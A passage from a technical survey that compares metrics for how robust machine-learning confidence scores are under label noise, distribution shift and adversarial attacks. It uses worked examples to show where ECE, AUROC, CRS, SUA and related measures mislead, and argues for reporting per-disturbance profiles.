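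Narrower bins contain fewer predictions, so the accuracy in each bin varies more by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 500 predictions with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, dividing them into 15 bins gives an ECE of about 0.05 on average. A small increase in ECE after a disturbance may therefore be due to chance. Lane describes a check called consistency resampling, which repeatedly draws artificial labels from an assumed relationship between score and accuracy and recomputes the metric each time. If the assumed relationship is perfect calibration, the results show how large ECE can get by chance.

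A score can have a low ECE and still not be useful, as with one of the methods that Finlay and colleagues tested on mathematics problems.

AUROC, by contrast, depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can stay the same while a system with a fixed threshold starts rejecting almost everything. AURC doesn't show this either, because it is calculated across all possible thresholds on the new data.

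Few studies check whether a threshold chosen beforehand still works on shifted data. Jaeger and colleagues did so for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with thresholds meant to keep the error rate below 15%. The error rate stayed below that limit on familiar images but began to exceed it on corrupted ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) runs a similar test on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. It sets a threshold using successful runs under familiar conditions, then measures how accurately and how early the threshold detects failures under shift.

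AUROC also depends on the mix of cases. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that benchmarks like ImageNet-C use a fixed mix of corruptions that a camera in use would not see. Suppose a network is right on 90% of clean images and 50% of noisy ones. Score A is always 0.9 for clean images and 0.5 for noisy ones. Score B ranks right answers above wrong ones 70% of the time, regardless of noise. If half the images are noisy, A has a higher AUROC than B, 0.74 compared with 0.70. If only 5% are noisy, A's AUROC drops to 0.59 and B's stays at 0.70. The paper proves that comparisons can depend on the mix even if half the answers in every group are right.

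Some versions of AUROC are somewhat robust to changes in the population. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that if a diagnostic model is calibrated, its AUROC equals its accuracy averaged over different proportions of ill and healthy patients. But the model's scores determine the weight of each proportion, so the average may not reflect the hospitals where doctors will use the model.

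Proper scoring rules depend on both accuracy and calibration, so a more accurate model can score better even if its confidence scores are less well calibrated. Suppose one network is right on 95% of corrupted images, another is right on 80%, and both always give a confidence score of 0.80. Counting only the top class, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.07 for the more accurate network and 0.16 for the other, although only the less accurate one is calibrated. Studies that compare confidence scores therefore need to split the Brier score into its parts or report it with other measures.

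*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports AUROC for detecting errors, AURC, error rates at four fixed levels of coverage, log loss, the Brier score and ECE. Together, these measures are more informative than any single one, but they don't produce a ranking unless one is given priority.

### What shared benchmarks leave out

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended networks, is the closest thing to a standard test of how well image classifiers withstand attacks. It tries to change each network's answers with a set of four attacks called AutoAttack, using each attack only on images that the previous ones failed on. It then ranks the networks by the share of images they still classify correctly. A separate ranking uses average accuracy on corrupted images.

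The AutoAttack and RobustBench rankings do not take confidence scores into account. AutoAttack counts an image as safe if the classifier still labels it correctly under attack, even if the confidence score changes. RobustBench also excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they are not robust. This rules out systems that rely on Monte Carlo dropout or randomised smoothing, two common ways of obtaining confidence scores.

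Croce and colleagues examined calibration, but only on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. Networks defended against small changes to every pixel had an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, and one reached 70%. Most were underconfident, as Ledda and colleagues also found. Rescaling the logits greatly narrowed the difference in ECE but didn't remove it. Many of the defended networks were also worse than ordinary ones at detecting unfamiliar images, as measured by AUROC. These results date from 2021 at the latest.

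OpenOOD, the best-known shared benchmark for unfamiliar inputs, ranks methods by how well they detect such inputs. A method can rank well even if the predictions it scores at 0.8 are not correct 80% of the time.

A newer benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), also uses AUROC as its main measure. It compares each score recorded after a disturbance begins with one from the same point in an undisturbed run. Without this pairing, a detector could seem to work only because its scores always rise toward the end of a run.

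### One score for three kinds of failure

In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) propose a single score, MACS, for misclassified, out-of-distribution and attacked inputs. For each of several layers in a trained network, MACS compresses the layer's signals, assigns them to clusters found in the training data, and estimates the class from the labels common in those clusters. The score is higher when the estimates from all these layers more closely match the typical pattern for the predicted class.

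Capelli and colleagues report AUROC for all three kinds of input. They also set a threshold that 95% of correctly classified familiar images pass, then measure how many unwanted inputs also pass. The table shows results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. PGD and CW are two standard label attacks. The AUROC for corrupted images appears only as a graph.

| Unwanted inputs | AUROC: MACS | AUROC: softmax | Passing the threshold: MACS | Passing the threshold: softmax |
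|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar images | 0.87 | 0.90 | 55% | 57% |
| Images with the mildest corruption | – | – | 81% | 84% |
| Images with the strongest corruption | – | – | 57% | 65% |
| Photographs of places | 0.88 | 0.84 | 40% | 49% |
| House numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 34% | 34% |
| Images altered by PGD | 0.87 | 0.55 | 53% | 71% |
| Images altered by CW | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% | 30% |

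The test uses the same threshold for every kind of input, which is a strength because an operator doesn't know in advance what will arrive. MACS had its clearest advantage on PGD attacks, which make the network confident in a wrong answer. The advantage was less clear on CW attacks, which move an image only just across the decision boundary, so the softmax score is already low. Even with MACS, more than half of the misclassified familiar images passed the threshold.

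The results for corrupted images are harder to interpret because the test treats every corrupted image as unwanted, even though the model may have correctly classified many of the mildly corrupted ones that passed. Jaeger and colleagues criticised OOD detection for the same problem.

Capelli and colleagues tested calibration only on unaltered images, where MACS was underconfident. None of the attacks targeted MACS, so the results don't support their claim that methods of this type are more robust by design. An attacker who knew about MACS could look for an image change that produces a wrong answer and also makes the inner layers resemble the typical pattern for that answer. Capelli and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can evade detectors that filter the image.

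Capelli and colleagues present MACS as a response to the European Union's AI Act, which they say requires transparency, explainability and human oversight for high-risk systems. These requirements could justify using confidence scores, but they don't determine how to measure the scores' robustness. The researchers chose AUROC and the 95% threshold themselves.

### Measures used across the literature

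The table compares eleven studies. One of them, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), tests whether maps of the image regions a network relied on help detect its errors.

| Study | Disturbance | Task | Main measures | Attack aimed at the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penso | Wrong calibration labels | Medical images | Calibration error with equal-sized bins | No attack |
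| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | Wrong training labels, new classes | Images | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | No attack |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Corruptions, new classes | Images, text, advertisements | ECE, Brier score | No attack |
| Malinin and colleagues | New climates, places and writing styles | Weather, translation, traffic | Area under an error curve, AUROC for shifted data | No attack |
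| *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* | Changes over time | Malware | Excess AURC, monthly AUROC for errors | No attack |
| *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* | New hospitals | Chest X-rays | AUROC for errors, AURC | No attack |
| *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* | Changed robot tasks | Robot control | AUROC for failures, balanced accuracy, detection time | No attack |
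| Finlay and colleagues | Unfamiliar questions | Language models | ECE, AUROC for errors, Brier score | No attack |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | Attacks | Images | AURC | Yes |
| Obadinma, Zhu and Guo | Attacks | Images | ECE | Yes |
| Capelli and colleagues | Corruptions, new classes, attacks | Images | AUROC, share passing a fixed threshold | No |

AUROC is the most common measure in the table, but not all the studies use it to measure the same ability. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use it for detecting unfamiliar images, while the chest X-ray study uses it for detecting errors, so an AUROC of 0.85 in one can't be compared with 0.85 in the other. None of the eleven studies covers label noise, shifted inputs and attacks together.

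The two studies that attack the confidence score directly use different measures, so neither shows how its defences would have done in the other's test. For example, compression scaling lowered ECE under attack, but it largely preserves the order of the scores, so it may do little to improve a measure based on that order.

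## Metrics proposed for robustness, and why none is shared

ECE and AUROC describe a model's confidence scores on one set of data. To measure robustness, researchers also have to choose how to compare scores on disturbed and undisturbed data, and this choice can reverse a ranking. If fog raises model A's ECE from 0.01 to 0.05 and model B's from 0.10 to 0.15, A is more robust by absolute increase (0.04 versus 0.05) but less robust by relative increase (400% versus 50%).

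| Comparison | Model A | Model B | Which looks more robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.05 | A |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.5 | B |
| ECE in fog | 0.05 | 0.15 | A |

The ratio is unreliable when the ECE on clear images is close to zero. If recalibration lowered A's ECE on clear images from 0.01 to 0.005 and left it at 0.05 in fog, the ratio would double to 10, even though calibration hadn't worsened in either condition. The difference has a milder form of the same problem, because improving a model only on clear images makes it look less robust. The ECE in fog avoids this, but it doesn't show whether the fog caused the error.

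### A reliability score for image classifiers

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, use both kinds of comparison. Their overall score averages five parts: accuracy on familiar data, the share of that accuracy that survives a shift, the share that survives label attacks, calibration, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. For accuracy under shift they take a ratio. If $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the accuracy on familiar data and $p_i$ the accuracy on shifted dataset $i$, then

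$$s_{\text{DS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{ID}}} .$$

For calibration they average the ECE over familiar and shifted data instead:

$$s_{\text{CAL}}=1-\frac{1}{0.5\,(N+1)}\Bigl(\text{ECE}_{\text{ID}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{ECE}_i\Bigr).$$

The 0.5 is the ECE of a two-class model that is always fully confident and right half the time. With more classes, ECE can exceed 0.5 and the calibration score can become negative.

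The calibration score measures average calibration, but not how much calibration changes between datasets. A model with an ECE of 0.02 on familiar data and 0.10 on each of three shifted datasets scores 0.84. A model with an ECE of 0.08 on all four datasets gets the same score, although the shifts did not change its ECE.

Corso and colleagues tested more than 500 models on three image collections from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occurred in practice. The shifted data were wildlife photographs from new cameras, satellite images from later years and tissue slides from new hospitals, plus mildly corrupted images. Calibration often got worse under shift. Models that were better calibrated on familiar data tended to remain so on the shifted wildlife and satellite images, but the tissue slides showed no strong relationship. Calibration under one shift was a weaker guide to calibration under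 another, so results on a single shifted dataset can't replace tests on others.

Temperature scaling generally improved the calibration score, but helped least on the slides. The best ensembles had an overall score about 0.12 higher than the best ordinary models, averaged over the three collections. For models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks, the gain was about 0.08.

The overall score comes closer to covering all three disturbances than the certified calibration error, which covers only attacks. But the overall score leaves out label noise and, like RobustBench, does not measure changes in confidence under attack.

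### Uncertainty about a number

In regression, a model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and can state its uncertainty as a standard deviation. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, propose several measures for this case and test them on the weather data from Shifts. The simplest divides the typical error by the typical stated uncertainty. With $\mu_i$ as the prediction, $\sigma_i$ as its standard deviation and $y_i$ as the observed temperature, the ratio is

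$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{RMV}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}} .$$

Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 2 degrees and its typical error is also 2 degrees. The ratio of error to standard deviation is 1, the ideal value. If the error grows to 3 degrees in a new climate and the predicted standard deviation stays at 2, the ratio rises to 1.5. If the predicted standard deviation also rises to 3, the ratio returns to 1. A model therefore scores better if it becomes less certain when it makes larger errors.

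However, opposite mistakes can cancel out. If half the predictions have errors of 1 degree and a stated uncertainty of 3, and the other half have errors of 3 and a stated uncertainty of 1, the ratio is again 1. Lakara and colleagues plot the ratio for growing shares of the data, starting with the most certain predictions, which would reveal the mismatch in this example.

Another of their measures, LENCE, starts from a regression version of ECE. This version, ENCE, sorts predictions into bins by stated uncertainty and averages the relative gap between uncertainty and error. A model that states the same uncertainty every time can get an ENCE of zero, so they add a penalty:

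$$\text{LENCE}=\log\Bigl(\text{ENCE}+\frac1{C_v}\Bigr),$$

where $C_v$ is the standard deviation of the stated uncertainties divided by their mean. If all temperatures really were equally hard to predict, stating the same uncertainty every time would be correct, but LENCE would be infinite.

The penalty also affects LENCE more than the calibration error does. For their ensemble, ENCE was 1.08 and the penalty, $1/C_v$, was 2.58, which gives a LENCE of 1.30. Halving ENCE would lower LENCE to 1.14. Raising $C_v$ from 0.39 to 0.55, the value for a single model, would lower it to 1.07 without any improvement in calibration.

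A third measure, LL-FU, seemed far better than the stated variance at identifying large errors. For a single model, the area under the curve of remaining error was 0.77 with LL-FU and 1.89 with the variance (lower is better). The formula is

$$\text{LL-FU}=\max\Bigl(0,\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)\Bigr)+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and Lakara and colleagues describe $x$ as a prediction. But a single model's prediction is $\mu$, so the last term would be zero and LL-FU would rank cases almost exactly as the variance does. The large difference suggests that $x$ is the observed temperature. If so, LL-FU contains the error it is supposed to identify, and nobody could compute it before knowing the outcome.

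### Rewarding scores that do not move

*ConfProBench* (Zhou, Chang and Wu, 2025) measures how much confidence scores change when the input is altered but its meaning stays the same. It tests language models that can also read images on judging worked solutions to science problems. For each step of a solution, the model outputs the probability that the step is correct. The confidence score is that probability if it is at least 0.5, and one minus that probability otherwise.

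Zhou and colleagues then replace words with synonyms, restructure sentences or alter the images, and check by hand that the meaning has survived. They call these changes adversarial, but they choose them at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones. Their Confidence Robustness Score (CRS) combines three quantities:

- CCR, the share of steps whose confidence score changes by more than 0.01.
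- ACCM, the average size of those changes.
- SCCR, the share of steps whose confidence score changes by more than 0.2.

They multiply ACCM and SCCR by five because these values are usually small:

$$\text{CRS}=0.4\,(1-\text{CCR})+0.4\,(1-5\,\text{ACCM})+0.2\,(1-5\,\text{SCCR}).$$

The most robust of the 14 models was Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Its confidence score changed on 15.83% of steps, by 0.0629 on average, and by more than 0.2 on only 0.04% of steps. Its CRS is therefore

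$$0.4\,(1-0.1583)+0.4\,(1-5\times0.0629)+0.2\,(1-5\times0.0004)=0.81 .$$

A model that gave every step a probability of 0.5 would never change its score, so it would get a perfect CRS of 1 (counting the average size of no changes as zero). Its scores would be useless for finding mistakes. MiniCPM-V-2 6 shows a similar problem in practice. On a scale where 100 is best, it got 68 for robustness and −48 for calibration, and its ECE was 45%. (The published components give a calibration score closer to −47.)

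CRS also misses reversed judgements. If a model gives a step a 0.9 probability of being correct, then 0.1 after a change of wording, its confidence score is 0.9 both times, so CRS counts this as perfect stability.

CRS can even improve when more scores change. Suppose 10% of the scores change by 0.15 and the rest stay the same, which gives a CRS of 0.66. If another 10% change by 0.05, the average size of the changes falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and CRS rises to 0.72.

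The factor of five also changes the ranking. GPT-4.1 has a CRS of 0.74 and GPT-4o has 0.57 when the factor is included, but GPT-4o is slightly higher without it, at 0.845 compared with 0.835, because its scores change less often than GPT-4.1's, though by larger amounts.

### Comparing sensitivity with uncertainty

A less strict approach is to let an answer change as long as the model is unsure of it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define

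$$\text{SUA}(x)=S(x)-\lambda H(x).$$

$S$ is the average distance between the model's output probabilities for the original input and for slightly altered versions of it, $H$ is the entropy of the original output probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to entropy. In one of the paper's examples, a small change to a question gives $S=0.34$ and $H=0.02$. With $\lambda=1$, the result is 0.32, a sign that the model is more certain than it should be. The score for a whole model is the average of these results, with negative ones counted as zero.

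SUA needs no true labels, which makes it easy to monitor, but it doesn't measure whether answers are right. A model that always gives the same wrong answer with complete certainty has zero sensitivity and zero entropy, so its SUA is zero, the value Hiremath and Hiremath describe as ideal. They acknowledge that SUA also misses cases where the meaning of a question changes but the answer doesn't, and that catching a single confident answer to an ambiguous question requires a separate measure.

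The evidence for SUA is weak. Its reported AUROC for detecting errors on question answering is 0.74, compared with 0.66 for agreement among repeated answers, but the models and datasets are not named. The proof that SUA limits the risk under altered inputs assumes that $\lambda H\ge\psi$, where $\psi$ is a quantity that depends on the entropy, but then uses $-\psi\le-\lambda H$, when the assumption implies the opposite inequality. The proof also replaces the largest possible change in the output with the average change, which can be much smaller.

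### Stability as a confidence score

Hiremath and Hiremath also use SUA to decide whether a model should answer a particular question. This makes SUA a confidence score, which itself needs testing for robustness. Two other papers from 2026 use the stability of a prediction the same way, so their "robustness" values don't measure how robust a confidence score is.

Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, ask how wrong a model's probability distribution could be before its answer would change. With their measure of distance between distributions, the answer depends only on the two highest class probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

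$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1}.$$

For softmax probabilities, $p_2/p_1=e^{-(z_1-z_2)}$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two highest logits. The formula then becomes

$$r=1-e^{-(z_1-z_2)} ,$$

so it ranks inputs exactly as the gap between the two logits does. For the earlier photograph with logits of 2.0 for cat and 1.0 for dog, $r$ is 0.63. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.39 without making the answer any easier or harder to change. Lassance and De Bock warn that the score may favour overconfident predictions, and they recommend calibrating the model first.

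In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) alter each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees or compressing it as a JPEG file. Their consistency score is higher when the network's answer stays the same and its softmax score barely changes. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the consistency score had an average AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary softmax score, and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

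They explain this with a proof. An image change can alter the answer only if the gap between the two highest logits is at most $\sqrt2$ times the size of the change in the logits. The original output already contains the gap, so consistency adds information only if, among images with the same original logits, the logits tend to change more when the answer is wrong. On unaltered images, they found almost no such tendency.

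When an attack makes a wrong answer look certain, the original output is misleading. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it, but far fewer of the attacks then changed the answer.

Stable predictions can still be wrong. On retinal scans, one ResNet-50 gave the same answer in 93% of tests with altered images but was right on only 62% of scans. Correcting for differences in how common each disease was in the training and test data closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy.

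### What an uninformative model would score

A useful check on any robustness metric is to apply it to a model that ignores its input. On a task with two equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "A" with a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and neither shifts nor attacks change its output, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. An equivalent in regression, such as temperature forecasting, is a model that always predicts the average temperature and gives the overall spread as its uncertainty.

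One older metric resists this trick. NetTrustScore, which Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, propose as a single number for trust, credits a right answer with its confidence score $C$ and a wrong answer with $1-C$, then averages. The uninformative model gets only 0.5. But NetTrustScore has the opposite weakness, since it rewards overconfidence. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected credit is

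$$p\,C+(1-p)(1-C),$$

which keeps rising with $C$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5. If a network is right 75.6% of the time and gives every answer the same score, an honest score of 0.756 earns 0.63, while a score of 1 earns 0.756. Wong and colleagues tested the metric only on undisturbed images. One could compute it before and after a disturbance, but the change would mix lost accuracy with worse confidence scores.

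| Metric | Data needed | Result for the uninformative model | Disturbances tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration score of Corso and colleagues | Labelled familiar and shifted inputs | 1 (best possible) | Shifts |
| Overall score of Corso and colleagues | The same, plus attacked and novel-class inputs | 0.80 out of 1 | Shifts, novel classes, label attacks |
| RMSE/RMV | Predictions and outcomes | 1 on familiar data (ideal) | New climates and seasons |
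| LENCE | Predictions and outcomes | Infinite (worst possible) | New climates and seasons |
| CRS | Original and altered inputs, without labels | 1 (best possible) | Changes that keep the meaning |
| SUA, averaged over inputs | Original and altered inputs, without labels | 0 (best possible) | Changes that keep the meaning |
| NetTrustScore | Labelled inputs | 0.50 out of 1 | None |

The uninformative model's overall score of 0.80 comes from an accuracy of 0.5, an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect scores on the other three parts. A much more useful classifier could have an accuracy of 0.95, keep 90% of it under shift but only 10% under attack, and score 0.85 for calibration and 0.80 for detection. Its overall score would be 0.72, so the uninformative model would rank higher.

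No metric in the table covers label noise. Each paper also uses its own models and data, so the published results can't show whether the metrics would rank the same models in the same order.

### Why one rule does not fit every disturbance

The central difficulty is that a good confidence score should respond differently to different disturbances.

| Disturbance | What the score should do | What a tester needs |
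|---|---|---|
| Wrong training or calibration labels | Match what clean labels would give | Clean test labels, and ideally a second model trained on clean labels |
| Shifted inputs | Follow accuracy | Labels for the new inputs |
| Novel-class inputs | Be low | Inputs known to belong to none of the classes |
| A harmless change to an input | Stay the same | The original and the altered input |

These requirements can conflict. Suppose fog lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and all its scores fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The network is still perfectly calibrated, but the CRS formula gives −1 because every score has moved by 0.3. If the scores had stayed at 0.9, CRS would be 1, even though the network would be 30 percentage points overconfident.

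Using CRS only for harmless changes isn't enough, because some harmless changes are also shifts. Slight blur doesn't turn a cat into a dog, so one could argue that the score for each photograph should stay the same. But if the network recognises 90% of sharp photographs and only 80% of blurred ones, its average score has to fall by ten points to stay calibrated. The scores can meet both requirements only if the blur doesn't affect accuracy.

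The size of a change to an image also doesn't determine whether the change is harmless. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, JPEG compression altered the pixels about half as much as a change in brightness did, but it changed 21.7% of the networks' answers, while the brightness change affected only 2.8%. The choice of changes also affected which networks looked most consistent. Rankings based on a single kind of change had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the ranking based on all six, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

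Every prediction on an input from a novel class is wrong, so the ECE on such inputs equals the average confidence score. For a softmax classifier, it can't fall below 0.5 with two classes or 0.01 with 100. Pooling novel and familiar inputs doesn't help, because the ECE then depends on their proportions, as AURC does. Lowering every score would reduce the ECE on novel inputs but make a calibrated model underconfident on familiar ones.

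Label noise usually affects a model during training, so researchers measure its effect by training one model on clean labels and another on noisy ones. The result therefore describes the training method. For shifts and attacks, researchers test the same model with and without the disturbance. Someone who has only the finished model can measure how it responds to fog, but not how cleaner training labels would have changed it.

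Even with both models available, the change in ECE can be misleading. In Khan and Misri's experiment, for example, a metric based on it would not have shown the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at 10% label noise.

Whether a model should lower its confidence score under attack depends on whether its answer is still correct. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training lowers the scores of attacked inputs, which helps if the answer is now wrong but does harm if it is still right. A metric that always rewards stable scores penalises this defence, while one that always rewards low scores under attack counts a successful underconfidence attack in the model's favour.

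### One number or a profile

The main argument for a single metric is that people have to choose between models. A buyer can't easily compare a dozen results for each of 50 models, and a public ranking needs one column to sort by. A fixed metric also makes it harder for researchers to highlight the test on which their method did best. Corso and colleagues argue that many applications need a model that is good at everything. They allow the weights of the five parts to vary by application, although they use equal weights themselves. They also acknowledge that the average loses detail.

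Their results are also a good reason not to average scores for different properties. For most pairs of properties, differences in one explained less than 20% of the differences in the other, so a model's calibration, for example, is a poor guide to its resistance to attack. An average lets a strength in one area make up for a serious weakness in another. Zhou and colleagues average robustness, calibration and a measure of how far the stated probability falls on incorrect steps. Gemini-2.5-flash came first on this average but tenth of 14 for robustness.

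The alternative is a profile that lists the results for each disturbance separately. For shifted inputs, it could give the accuracy, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, and the AUROC for detecting errors. For novel classes, it could give the share of inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand. The results for attacks should come from attacks on the confidence score itself, and those for label noise from models trained at several stated noise rates and tested on clean labels. A profile takes more work to produce and doesn't automatically rank the models, but it reveals when a model's confidence scores can't separate correct predictions from errors, because the AUROC is then 0.5.

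A user who knows how serious each kind of mistake is can still reduce a profile to a single number. Suppose models A and B each process 100 foggy images, using a confidence threshold chosen on clear ones. Sending an image to a person carries a penalty of 1.

| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Images sent to a person | Total cost if an accepted error costs 10 | Total cost if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
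| A | 9 | 40 | 130 | 85 |
| B | 3 | 80 | 110 | 95 |

Model B has the lower total loss when errors are heavily penalized; otherwise model A does. The same calculation works for novel-class inputs, where every accepted answer is an error, and for attacked inputs or models trained on noisy labels, as long as the tester knows the true answers. This puts all the disturbances on one scale without requiring the score to respond to each in the same way. But the total also depends on the threshold and on how often each disturbance occurs. These differ between a hospital and a photo-sorting app, so the result applies to one use and does not rank models in general.
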